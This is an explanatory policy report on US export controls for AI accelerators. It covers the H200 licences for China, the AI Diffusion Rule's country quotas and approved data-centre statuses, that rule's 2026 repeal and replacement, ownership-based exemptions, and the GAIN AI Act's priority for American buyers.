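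On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China if the government received 25% of the revenue, and that AMD, Intel and other American companies could have the same terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the new review policy in January, and its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presented the policy as following the president's announcement. Some accounts therefore date case-by-case review to December, although the regulations changed only on 15 January.

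Collecting the 25% was legally awkward, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge for considering a licence application. In January the administration also imposed a 25% tariff on the H200 and similar chips, and lawyers at ArentFox Schiff suggested that the government may be using the tariff to collect its share without breaking the ban on fees. The licensing rule makes this workable. An H200 made in Taiwan has to pass through American customs before it can go to China, because the laboratory test must take place in the United States and the new policy covers only exports from there.

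A tariff and a share of revenue can yield different amounts at the same rate. If Nvidia declares a chip at $20,000 when it enters the United States and then sells it in China for $25,000, a 25% tariff brings in $5,000, while a 25% share of revenue brings in $6,250. In either case the government earns money only if it allows sales, which gives it a financial reason to approve applications that officials are meant to judge on national-security grounds.

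The US government normally keeps licensing decisions confidential. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish its decisions on AI chip sales to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called this the most detailed public disclosure in the Act's history. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. The government approved 879,868 of them, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), or about 26%.

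The largest approvals went to a few internet companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026):

| Corporate group | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Yes |
| ByteDance | 150,000 | Not among the four the committee named |
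| Alibaba | 75,000 | Yes |
| DiDi | 75,000 | Not among the four the committee named |
| Kuaishou | 75,000 | Not among the four the committee named |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Yes |
| BYD | 4,000 | Yes |

These seven groups account for 572,000 chips, about 65% of the total.

The limit for each approved buyer was 75,000 chips. In May, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* multiplied this by ten buyers to get a maximum of 750,000 Nvidia chips. Tencent's total was 150,000 because, according to EconoTimes, Nvidia received approval to sell 75,000 chips to Tencent Technology and AMD received approval to sell another 75,000 to Oriental Power Holdings, which Tencent wholly owns. ByteDance also reached 150,000 by buying from both sellers, with AMD's chips going to a subsidiary. BIS considers a buyer's ultimate parent when it decides whether the buyer needs special treatment, but it apparently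 did not add up a group's purchases when it set the limit.

Accounts also differ on how many companies BIS approved. In May, Reuters counted about ten companies cleared to buy the H200, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. In November, a *New York Times* investigation counted about two dozen, but that figure included companies approved to build the chips into servers as well as the final buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Neither count covers all the buyers in the House records, which also include AMD's customers.

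The dates can also be reconciled. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* reports that the Commerce Department has issued H200 licences since the spring of 2026, while the committee describes approvals between December 2025 and May 2026. The committee's period begins in the month of Trump's announcement, but BIS may not have approved anything then. The new policy took effect only in mid-January and applications moved slowly, so most of the licences probably came later in the period.

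Critics focused on which companies received approval. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Outlook India quoted Chris McGuire, a former US official, who called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had done any serious national-security review. Two facts weaken this criticism. Some of the approved companies joined the Pentagon's list of companies with military links only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr, citing Bloomberg Law. BIS also applies a different test from the Pentagon's, since the January rule excludes "military end users" under a separate definition in the export regulations. The criticism still has some force, because a company usually has military links before the Pentagon lists it.

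The committee was also worried about some of the intermediaries. It said Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales, though this was a suspicion, not a finding that anyone had smuggled chips. The *New York Times* found that some approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. Checking only the final buyer would leave a large gap, because an assembler can divert a chip before the approved buyer receives it.

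### From approval to delivery

BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved sales as "Approved, not shipped". Five months after Trump's announcement, Nvidia and AMD had permission to sell almost 880,000 chips but had delivered none.

Slow licensing seems to explain the early part of the delay. Months after the White House agreed to the sales, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had orders from China but had not sold a single H200 there, and blamed processing delays at BIS. But slow licensing can't explain why chips didn't ship once their licences had been granted.

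By then Nvidia also needed China's consent. The Next Web reported that when Huang travelled to Beijing with Trump, he wanted Chinese officials to allow the H200 deliveries that Washington had already cleared. China has its own reasons to limit such imports, including protecting its domestic chip makers. Buyers with US approval could therefore still be unable to take delivery.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told the House committee that chip shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India. In November, Nvidia said its approvals were subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that "despite receiving some licences, we have since stopped shipping H200s to China", according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

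These accounts are consistent if deliveries were zero in May and small in July, and Nvidia's deliveries ended before late November. The number of chips that reached China under these licences is therefore above zero and probably far below 879,868, but neither Nvidia nor the government has published it. AMD's deliveries after May are less clear because Nvidia's statement covers only its own chips.

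Nvidia gave no reason for stopping, but because of the shortage, stopping cost it little. Other customers were waiting for more accelerators than it could make, and the H200 uses high-bandwidth memory that other products need. The company had told investors to expect no revenue from China. Sales of less advanced chips there brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, but that was only about 2% of its total revenue.

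The quantity on an export licence is the maximum that can be sold. For an H200 to reach a Chinese data centre legally, the US government must license it, the Chinese government must let it in, and Nvidia must choose to send it. Any of the three can stop the sale by refusing, and the buyer can also withdraw.

The ceiling still matters after a halt, however. BIS licences normally last four years unless BIS revokes them, so Nvidia could resume deliveries under an existing licence without applying again if China agreed and the conditions still held. An unused licence may become important when the shortage eases or relations between the two governments improve.

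### What Congress would change

Members of both parties were already pressing for tighter controls when Mast published the records. Their case gained support after the *New York Times* reported in October that US intelligence officials believed that a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. In the following weeks, lawmakers worked to attach several chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act. The AI OVERWATCH Act would change who can approve sales, and the Chip Security Act would make it easier to see where chips go after a sale.

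As first introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the administration to send licences for advanced chips to Congress, which would have had 30 days to review and possibly block them, much as it can with large arms sales. Lawmakers would have seen individual licences before any chips shipped, whereas Mast published the H200 records six months after the date on BIS's tables.

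The revised bill relies on a ban instead. Lau and colleagues, writing on 1 December, described a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on giving Chinese companies remote access to them. Maggie Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for "at least 18 months", and that it included provisions against remote access from overseas data centres. The bill may set different terms for different chips, or the two accounts may reflect different drafts. The difference matters because an 18-month ban beginning in late December 2026 could end in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will still be useful for many jobs.

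A statutory ban on exporting Blackwell chips to China would change little at first, because BIS already reviews those exports under a presumption of denial and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have the chips. BIS moved the H200 out of the presumption of denial with a single rule that took effect on publication, and the ban would mainly prevent it from doing the same for Blackwell later. A ban that starts at Blackwell's level would not cover the H200, which is a generation older, so BIS could go on licensing it case by case.

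The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips, or to monitor inventories, to help prevent diversion to countries such as China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants officials to be able to tell which country each exported chip has gone to.

A trusted server can check roughly where a chip is without a satellite receiver. It sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A reply that quick to a server in Singapore would show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network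 can also cause a delay.

Location checks have other limits. If a smuggler keeps a chip offline, officials learn only that it has stopped responding. The checks also don't identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents an accelerator in Malaysia would pass. But inspectors can use a missing response to decide which data centre to visit, and BIS would no longer have to rely on a buyer's word that its chips are still there.

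Nvidia has opposed a legal requirement of this kind, and an industry group it belongs to argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. That argument is now harder to sustain. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, which it offered to customers as an option. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. Nvidia's own requirement is still weaker than a law, because Nvidia can decide which customers it covers and can later drop it.

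By 4 December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include both bills in the final defence package, and Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had given the last approval they needed, according to people who spoke to Eastland. These people said the bills had changed very little. The leaders had not yet released the text, so the length of the Blackwell ban and the wording of the location requirement were not public. Both chambers still had to pass the package. They have done so every year for half a century, but the White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

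## Country quotas and lists of approved customers

An export licence covers one sale at a time. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (90 FR 4544 in the Federal Register), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set in advance how much AI computing power most countries could import through 2027, using national quotas and lists of approved data-centre companies. BIS never enforced the rule, but it is still the most complete scheme any government has written for allocating compute.

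### Three groups of countries

The AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful accelerators to the whole world, but its terms varied widely by destination. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

| Group | Members | Treatment of the most powerful chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence if the owner came from this group, kept the chips within it and signed a certificate |
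| Capped countries | Nearly everyone else | BIS would normally approve licences until the country reached its cap, then refuse them |
| Embargoed countries | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China | Presumption of denial |

Lawyers often called the partners Tier 1 and the capped countries Tier 2, as in Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120, while Zipp's *The Final Countdown* (2025) puts it at about 150.

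Ten members of the European Union, including Spain and Ireland, were partners, while others, such as Poland and Portugal, had caps. The chip owner's home country also mattered, wherever the chips were. A Brazilian company couldn't use the partners' exception for a data centre in France, because Brazil was a capped country.

### Approved data-centre companies

A company could avoid the caps by becoming a "validated end user", a customer that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS opened this programme to data centres in 2024, and the Diffusion Rule then split it into a universal status and a national one.

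Universal status was for companies with headquarters in a partner country, including the United States. One approval covered data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, and BIS aimed to decide complete applications within 30 days. The limits were shares of everything the corporate group owned:

- No more than 25% of its AI computing power could be outside the partner countries.
- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside them.
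- An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

An American group with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 in capped countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. The limits were in proportion to the company's total, so a European cloud company that owned 10,000 H100s could have put only 700 in Brazil, fewer than an unapproved Brazilian buyer could import each year under the low-volume exception.

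National status was open to companies from both capped and partner countries, but it covered only one country at a time. Its limits were set quantities that rose every quarter until 2027. A company from a capped country could get it only if its government had an arrangement with the US government, and BIS could revoke it if either government withdrew from the arrangement.

For a company to be approved, its data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that handle the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Rooms with the main servers couldn't have windows. The company had to remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, show that it had no ties to the military or intelligence customers that US export rules restrict, and report twice a year where its chips were. Applicants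 for national status also had to list their customers and explain how they could prove that the chips hadn't left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

Neither status allowed a company to train the most advanced closed models in a capped country without further permission, but the company could still run finished models there for customers.

### The limits in H100s

In H100s, the rule's limits come to:

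| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Country cap with the largest possible increase | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National status, one company in one country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| National status, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National status, last quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
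| National status, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limits came to such round numbers of H100s that officials probably chose them in H100s and then converted them. The country cap was equivalent to only about 22,000 B200s.

The cap covered all three years together, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had no allowance left until 2028. BIS didn't count chips exported before 2025. It could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if the country's government gave assurances to the US government, but its list of countries that had done so was empty when it published the rule.

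### One order for 20,000 H100s

Suppose a Polish cloud company wanted 20,000 H100s in 2025, which is about 316 million TPP, or 40% of Poland's cap.

Without approved status, the company needed its seller to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order. BIS would normally have approved the sale if other buyers had taken 30,000 H100s or fewer. If they had taken 40,000, only 10,000 would have remained, and BIS would have refused the rest of the order under a "policy of denial", which leaves less room for exceptions than a presumption of denial. The company could have imported the other 10,000 through the low-volume exception, but at 1,700 a year this would have taken six years. Creating subsidiaries wouldn't have sped this up, because the exception gave each ultimate parent a single allowance.

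With national status, the same company could have imported all 20,000 at once without a licence for each shipment, because its ceiling in the first quarter of 2025 was already twice that number. By 2027 it could have had 320,000 H100s, more than six times the cap for the whole of Poland.

Everyone in Poland without status would have drawn on the same 50,000, including a university, a bank, and a German cloud company that hadn't applied for approval. The rule didn't divide the cap among buyers, so those who got licences first would have used it up. Nvidia and AMD would also have competed for it, because a licence for either company's chips reduced what was left. A large buyer therefore had a reason to order early and leave nothing for its competitors. The purchase-order requirement did little to discourage this, since the order could be conditional on BIS's approval.

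BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that a company's licensed chips counted towards the national cap until it gained approved status, after which its new imports counted only towards its own ceiling. If the Polish cloud company had won approval, other buyers would have had more of the cap to share. The company would still have had to wait in Nvidia's queue, but it could have told its lenders that its imports no longer depended on how much of the cap its Polish competitors used.

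A subsidiary of an American company with universal status could also have installed 20,000 H100s in Poland, but under the 7% limit the whole group would have had to own the equivalent of about 286,000 H100s. Only a few companies were close to that size. A buyer that needed fewer than 1,700 chips a year would have gained almost nothing from either status.

### The case for caps, and the objections

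In the rule's preamble (FR Tracker, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025), BIS argued that more capable models would help hostile governments with military planning, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could make it easier for people without expert training to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also expected large benefits in health, education and food supply if trustworthy companies ran the models under secure conditions. The rule was meant to let those companies grow while limiting how much computing power could build up elsewhere.

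A cap also limits smuggling without requiring officials to catch anyone, because smugglers first need chips to arrive legally in a third country, and the cap limits how many can. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities suspected of diverting chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and runs data centres in Malaysia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). If all of those purchases had counted towards Malaysia's cap, they would have exceeded it unless Megaspeed had paid more than $96,000 for each H100's worth of computing power, far more than an H100 cost. Megaspeed denies diverting any chips, and the cap would also have stopped an honest company from buying that many.

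BIS published limits for three years so that companies could plan, but declined to set later ones because the technology and the politics were changing too fast. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) suggested that the concerns behind the rule would outlast the Biden administration. That was partly right, because the Trump administration dropped the quotas but kept, and later extended, the practice of treating buyers according to where their parent companies are based.

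Chip makers objected strongly. Zipp reported that a major one called the controls "misguided", and Morrison Foerster recalled protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The chip makers had a commercial interest, since the caps limited their sales in most countries. Their immediate loss might have been small, because in a shortage they could have sold the same chips elsewhere. The longer-term risk was more serious, because a government that expected to reach its cap had a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

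Capped countries could more reasonably complain that the rule gave each of them the same quota, whatever its size. Estonia could have imported about a thousand times as many chips per person as India. The quota didn't match the risk of diversion either. Fifty thousand H100s would have been far more than Estonia was likely to use, leaving plenty that could be diverted, while India could have used many times that number.

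The rule also favoured foreign owners. Five American companies with universal status, each owning the equivalent of a million H100s, could together have installed 350,000 in one capped country, while all the local companies without status shared 50,000. Local companies could apply for national status, but that depended on their government reaching an arrangement with Washington, so negotiations that a Polish company had no part in could have held up its growth.

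### Suspension and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, BIS announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would write a replacement. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the new requirements in the meantime, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

The announcement didn't remove the Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations, however. In mid-2026 the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) noted that BIS still hadn't formally repealed it. Exporters had to work out which parts of the printed rules still mattered. Mondaq described their confusion over the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which the Diffusion Rule had absorbed.

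BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, about eighteen months after the announcement. The same document, which Gayed (2026) cites as 91 FR 74970 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, introduced BIS's control on data centres renting compute to Chinese companies. The repeal removed the quotas, the partners' exception, the low-volume exception, the two data-centre statuses and a control on the weights of advanced models. BIS kept an exception that lets manufacturers move chips between countries during production.

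### Five countries and the UAE

The replacement has no national caps. BIS now requires licences for particular countries and exempts some buyers there because of who owns them.

In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the exemption applies if either the final recipient or the end user is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The seller reports to BIS every month, and the reports contain detailed product information, according to WilmerHale.

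Two cloud companies, one owned by a company in Texas and the other by a family in Kuala Lumpur, might each want 5,000 H200s for neighbouring buildings in Johor, Malaysia. The Texan-owned company's supplier can ship as soon as the chips are ready and report the sale afterwards. The Malaysian-owned company's supplier needs a licence before shipping. If BIS takes six months to decide, the Texan-owned company may already have signed up the tenants that both wanted.

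American companies have more freedom under this arrangement than they would have had under the Diffusion Rule. That rule would have barred a company with universal status from placing more than 7% of its computing power in Malaysia and required it to meet strict security standards. The exemption has no such cap, and its main condition is reporting. The companies still face the separate control on renting compute to Chinese customers.

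The list of countries changed before BIS published it. The Tech Portal relayed an earlier report by The Information that also named Norway and South Africa. Less than two years earlier, the Diffusion Rule had placed Norway among the 18 most trusted foreign partners. Because the Secretary of Commerce can still add countries, a company choosing where to build can't be sure that its chosen country will still be off the list when the building opens.

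The United Arab Emirates has separate terms under a July 2026 rule connected to its chip agreements with Washington. According to Holland & Knight, a sale to the UAE requires a licence unless the US government has pre-approved every entity involved. A single unapproved distributor therefore makes a licence necessary, even if the final buyer is approved. BIS reviews these applications under a presumption of approval, so involving an unapproved entity usually delays a sale rather than blocking it.

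An approved company in the UAE can thus receive chips without a licence even though it isn't American. A Malaysian company has no similar list to join. It can apply for a licence or rent computing power from a company that already has chips, and the easiest option may be an American company nearby.

### Approved chip designers

BIS also approves chip design companies, which affects who can use the most advanced factories. A fabricator such as TSMC may not know where its dies will end up. A Chinese company could order AI chips through a foreign design firm acting as a front, then collect them once they were finished.

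BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the day after the Diffusion Rule, made fabricators and packagers responsible for proving that a chip is not restricted. BIS presumes that any chip made with an advanced manufacturing process is a restricted data-centre accelerator. The fabricator needs a licence to deliver such a chip unless it can overcome that presumption, most simply by showing that the designer has the right status.

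"Approved" designers have applied to BIS and are on its published list. "Authorised" designers have a temporary status that lets them keep producing while they seek approval. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that US export rules treat favourably. ArentFox Schiff noted that they also face extra checks and quarterly reporting.

From April 2026, a designer was due to keep the temporary status for only 180 days after applying for approval, but BIS (2026) postponed this change to 31 December. A designer that applies on that day will keep the status until about the end of June 2027, and its production could then stop if BIS hasn't decided on the application.

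Israel isn't in either group of countries, so Israeli designers can't be authorised. Holland & Knight warned that they would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them. A fabricator could need a licence to deliver advanced car processors to the Israeli company that designed them, even if that company has no Chinese owners or customers. The November 2026 rule also removed some of the other ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

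### What the tests measure, and how owners can pass them

Most of these tests depend on where a company has its headquarters or whether it is on a list. Officials can check both quickly, but neither is direct evidence of whether the chips, or the computing power, will reach someone who shouldn't have them.

A reasonable argument for relying on an American headquarters is that US authorities can demand records from a parent company in Texas, fine it, and prosecute its executives. This would be much harder with a private company in Kuala Lumpur. The argument supports the exemption because American companies are easier to punish if they break the rules, but it doesn't show that they are less likely to break them.

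That argument weakens if the headquarters is mostly a formality. The family that owns the Malaysian cloud company could set up a holding company in Texas and exchange its shares in the Malaysian business for shares in the new parent. The ultimate parent would then be American, at least on paper, while the chips, managers and customers all stayed in Johor. BIS could object that a company's headquarters is wherever its executives run it. The family might then move two or three executives to Texas, which would cost little compared with a delay to an order worth more than $100 million.

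Owners can also qualify for the exemption by selling the business to a real American company. If a data centre in Malaysia can get chips sooner under American ownership, an American buyer can afford to pay more for it than a local one. Over time, the test could increase American ownership of data centres in the five countries, even if the risk of diversion stays the same.

The ultimate-parent test can also miss divided ownership. Suppose three unconnected Chinese companies each own a third of a cloud company in Japan. Together they own all of it, but none has a majority, so the seller could plausibly conclude that the cloud company has no Chinese parent and that the sale needs no licence.

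BIS has written stricter ownership tests for other purposes. Under a September 2025 rule described by the law firm Paul Weiss (2025), restrictions on blacklisted companies also applied to any foreign company in which one or more of them together owned 50% or more. The three Chinese owners in Japan would have failed that test if they had all been on the blacklist, but it didn't apply to Chinese companies in general. About six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with a possible extension.

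In deciding whether to approve data-centre companies under the Diffusion Rule, BIS planned to consider their finances, their senior managers and anything else that gave people in an embargoed country influence over them. Applicants had to report Chinese stakes, and a company listed mainly on a partner country's stock exchange could leave out only those below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. A 49% Chinese shareholder would have been a serious problem for an applicant, even though a stake of that size doesn't by itself give a company a Chinese ultimate parent.

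BIS now puts part of this work on the people who sell and run data centres. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters have to find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Holland & Knight reads this as a broader test than ownership alone. But the test concerns customers who rent compute, and it would catch the Texan holding company only if the chips' eventual users had Chinese links.

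Lists of named companies are harder to get around by rearranging shareholdings, because officials examine each applicant. But an approval is based on the company's situation at the time of the review. Someone might buy an approved UAE company or chip designer because it is on the list, and BIS would have to notice the sale and review the company again.

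## Rules that put American buyers first

The November 2026 exemption favours American-owned companies that build data centres in five foreign countries. A year earlier, senators from both parties had proposed the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which would have required companies to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and to certify that they had no overdue American orders. Congress dropped the bill from the 2025 defence package, but BIS put a milder version of the idea into its January 2026 review policy for the H200.

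### What the GAIN AI Act would have required

Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered the act in September 2025 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In its text (*GAIN AI Act of 2025*, Congressional Record, 2025), they argued that Americans were waiting many months for chips while sellers supplied countries under a US arms embargo and countries close to them. They blamed the wait on these sales, which they said took finished chips away from Americans and used up production capacity that could have made chips for Americans.

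In November, Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the act as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It covered data-centre chips and computers under control numbers 3A090 and 4A090, as well as some weaker chips with fast memory or connections. A memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes a second was enough to qualify, so the bill would have covered Nvidia's H20, which the company designed for China with a TPP of only about 2,400. The bill excluded chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, even if they came from the same factories.

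A seller would have needed a licence to supply these chips to anyone located or headquartered in a "country of concern", or with an ultimate parent there. The countries of concern were Country Group D:5, the countries in a separate group for embargoed and terrorist-supporting states, Hong Kong and Macau. BIS already required licences for most of these sales. The bill's main addition was a certificate, in which the seller had to confirm that:

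- it had given Americans a right of first refusal on the chips
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that depended on a similar production process, infrastructure or supply
- it couldn't reasonably foresee that the sale would cause such a backlog within 12 months, or reduce critical production capacity for American buyers
- it wasn't giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans

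BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certificate. It would have reviewed applications with one as usual, and could still have refused them.

Under the right of first refusal, if Nvidia had wanted to send 20,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company, it would have had to publish a notice and give Americans at least 15 business days to respond. If a hospital group in Ohio had asked for 500 chips, Nvidia would have had to serve it first, as long as the group took "material steps" to complete the purchase within another 15 business days. Nvidia could then have applied to export the other 19,500. The two waiting periods add up to about six weeks, all before BIS would have begun its review.

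A seller had a backlog if it had failed to fill an order within "commercially standard" lead times, or was unable to do so. An order meant a purchase order, an enforceable contract or another ordinary commercial request that specified a quantity, a price and a delivery time. The definition set no minimum size, so one late order was enough.

If several Americans wanted the same chips, BIS could not choose among them, so the seller would decide. Sellers didn't have to publish customers' names, prices or delivery schedules. The certificate didn't apply to chips that a company designed and made exclusively for its own use. The bill did not require American buyers to use the chips in the United States, so an American cloud company could have claimed chips for a data centre abroad.

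The bill also included an exemption that American companies wanted. It would have let a "trusted United States person" ship chips without a licence to any country that wasn't a country of concern, if the company kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, pass annual audits or attest that it was complying, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the exemption had no per-country limit.

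The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced, was nearly the same as the Senate bill, but its exemption would have waived section 742.6 of the regulations, which contains BIS's main licence requirement for AI chips. The Senate bill cited section 742.4 instead, so its exemption might not have worked without a correction.

The sponsors had already softened the act by November. The September amendment would have made sellers publish the price and quantity of each proposed sale, and created an online portal where Americans could combine small requests to buy a whole shipment. It also set out a policy of refusing all licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if no American buyer was waiting. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described an early version that also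 required foreign buyers not to use the chips to undercut American competitors outside the buyers' home market.

### The lobbying in 2025 and the hearing in 2026

The Senate's defence bill included the GAIN AI Act and the House's did not, according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, Eastland reported, and the negotiators left it out. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren said Huang had won "another year with no new restrictions", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

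At the same hearing, Huang said that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why, in that case, Nvidia had spent what he put at $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill, and reminded Huang that he had called it "detrimental" to the United States. Huang replied that he didn't recall saying so and didn't know the bill's details. Eastland confirmed that Huang had made the remark to reporters at the Capitol in late 2025.

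Huang's two positions are compatible, since a company can prefer to serve American customers first and still oppose a law requiring proof that it did so. But his 2026 statement makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that putting American customers first is wrong in principle.

### The conditions on H200-class chips

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips to China to case-by-case review, provided that the seller certified several things about supply. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS said in a press release that sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

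Under the rule, the seller must show that the United States has enough of the chip and that filling the Chinese order won't delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. The condition on delays covers every advanced chip the seller makes, not only the H200, so a delay to a US customer's Blackwell order would count, though the rule allows for "normal lead times". The seller must also certify that the exports won't divert foundry capacity, anywhere in the world, that would otherwise make equally or more advanced chips for American users.

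The Bureau of Industry and Security can check these certificates by any method it likes, but American buyers get no notice of a proposed sale to China and no right to claim the chips. A start-up that suspects an export delayed its order can complain, but the rule doesn't entitle it to an answer.

The third supply condition is a cap on volume. For each model of chip, the total TPP exported to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American count runs from the model's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. Every chip of one model has the same TPP, so the TPP cancels out:

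chips of one model sent to China ≤ 0.5 × chips of that model shipped to US customers

If American customers have received 1 million H200s, with an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 billion, the cap is 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. China would then have one third of the combined total. To ship the maximum of 750,000 H200s to its ten approved buyers, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 1.5 million in the United States. Nvidia has to give BIS the American figure when it applies, but doesn't have to publish it.

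The cap changes character when American buyers move on to a newer chip. The figures below are invented to show how it works:

| End of year | H200s shipped to US customers that year | Total since launch | Cap on total shipments to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2026 | 100,000 | 1,100,000 | 550,000 |
| 2027 | 0 | 1,100,000 | 550,000 |

If Chinese companies took 200,000 H200s in 2026, they could take another 350,000 in 2027 even if Americans bought none that year. After that, sales to China would have to stop, because American purchases of Blackwell and Rubin chips don't raise the H200 total. The cap therefore doesn't guarantee that Americans receive more chips than China in any particular year.

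By then the cap would be restricting exports of chips that few Americans wanted, though it would still limit China's computing power. Suppose American customers in the example had also bought 2 million B200s. Their H200s and B200s would have an aggregate TPP of about 89 billion. China's 550,000 H200s would have 8.7 billion, about 10% of the American total instead of 50%.

A chip made only for China would have a cap of zero. The same might apply to a revised H200 with less memory, because the rule identifies a chip by its TPP, memory, connection speed and power use. If so, Nvidia would have to sell the revised version to Americans before sending any to China.

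### Does a withheld chip reach a waiting American?

Whether a chip that doesn't go to China helps an American buyer depends on what that buyer is waiting for.

The claim is most plausible when Chinese and American buyers want the same chip. If Nvidia has 10,000 finished H200s and refuses a Chinese order for them, another customer can have them within weeks. But the next customer may be a French cloud company, and neither the November bill nor BIS's rule puts Americans ahead of French buyers. If an American buyer does get the chips, it may be one of the largest cloud companies rather than the small businesses, start-ups and universities that the bill's sponsors mentioned.

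For priority to help American buyers, they must also want more H200s than they can already get. In September 2025, when Banks and Warren proposed the act, Nvidia said that it could fill new H200 orders promptly, so withholding the chips from China would have helped few Americans. By late 2026 the case for withholding them was stronger. H200 rents had risen by 160% since January, which suggests that American cloud companies could have found customers for more of the chips.

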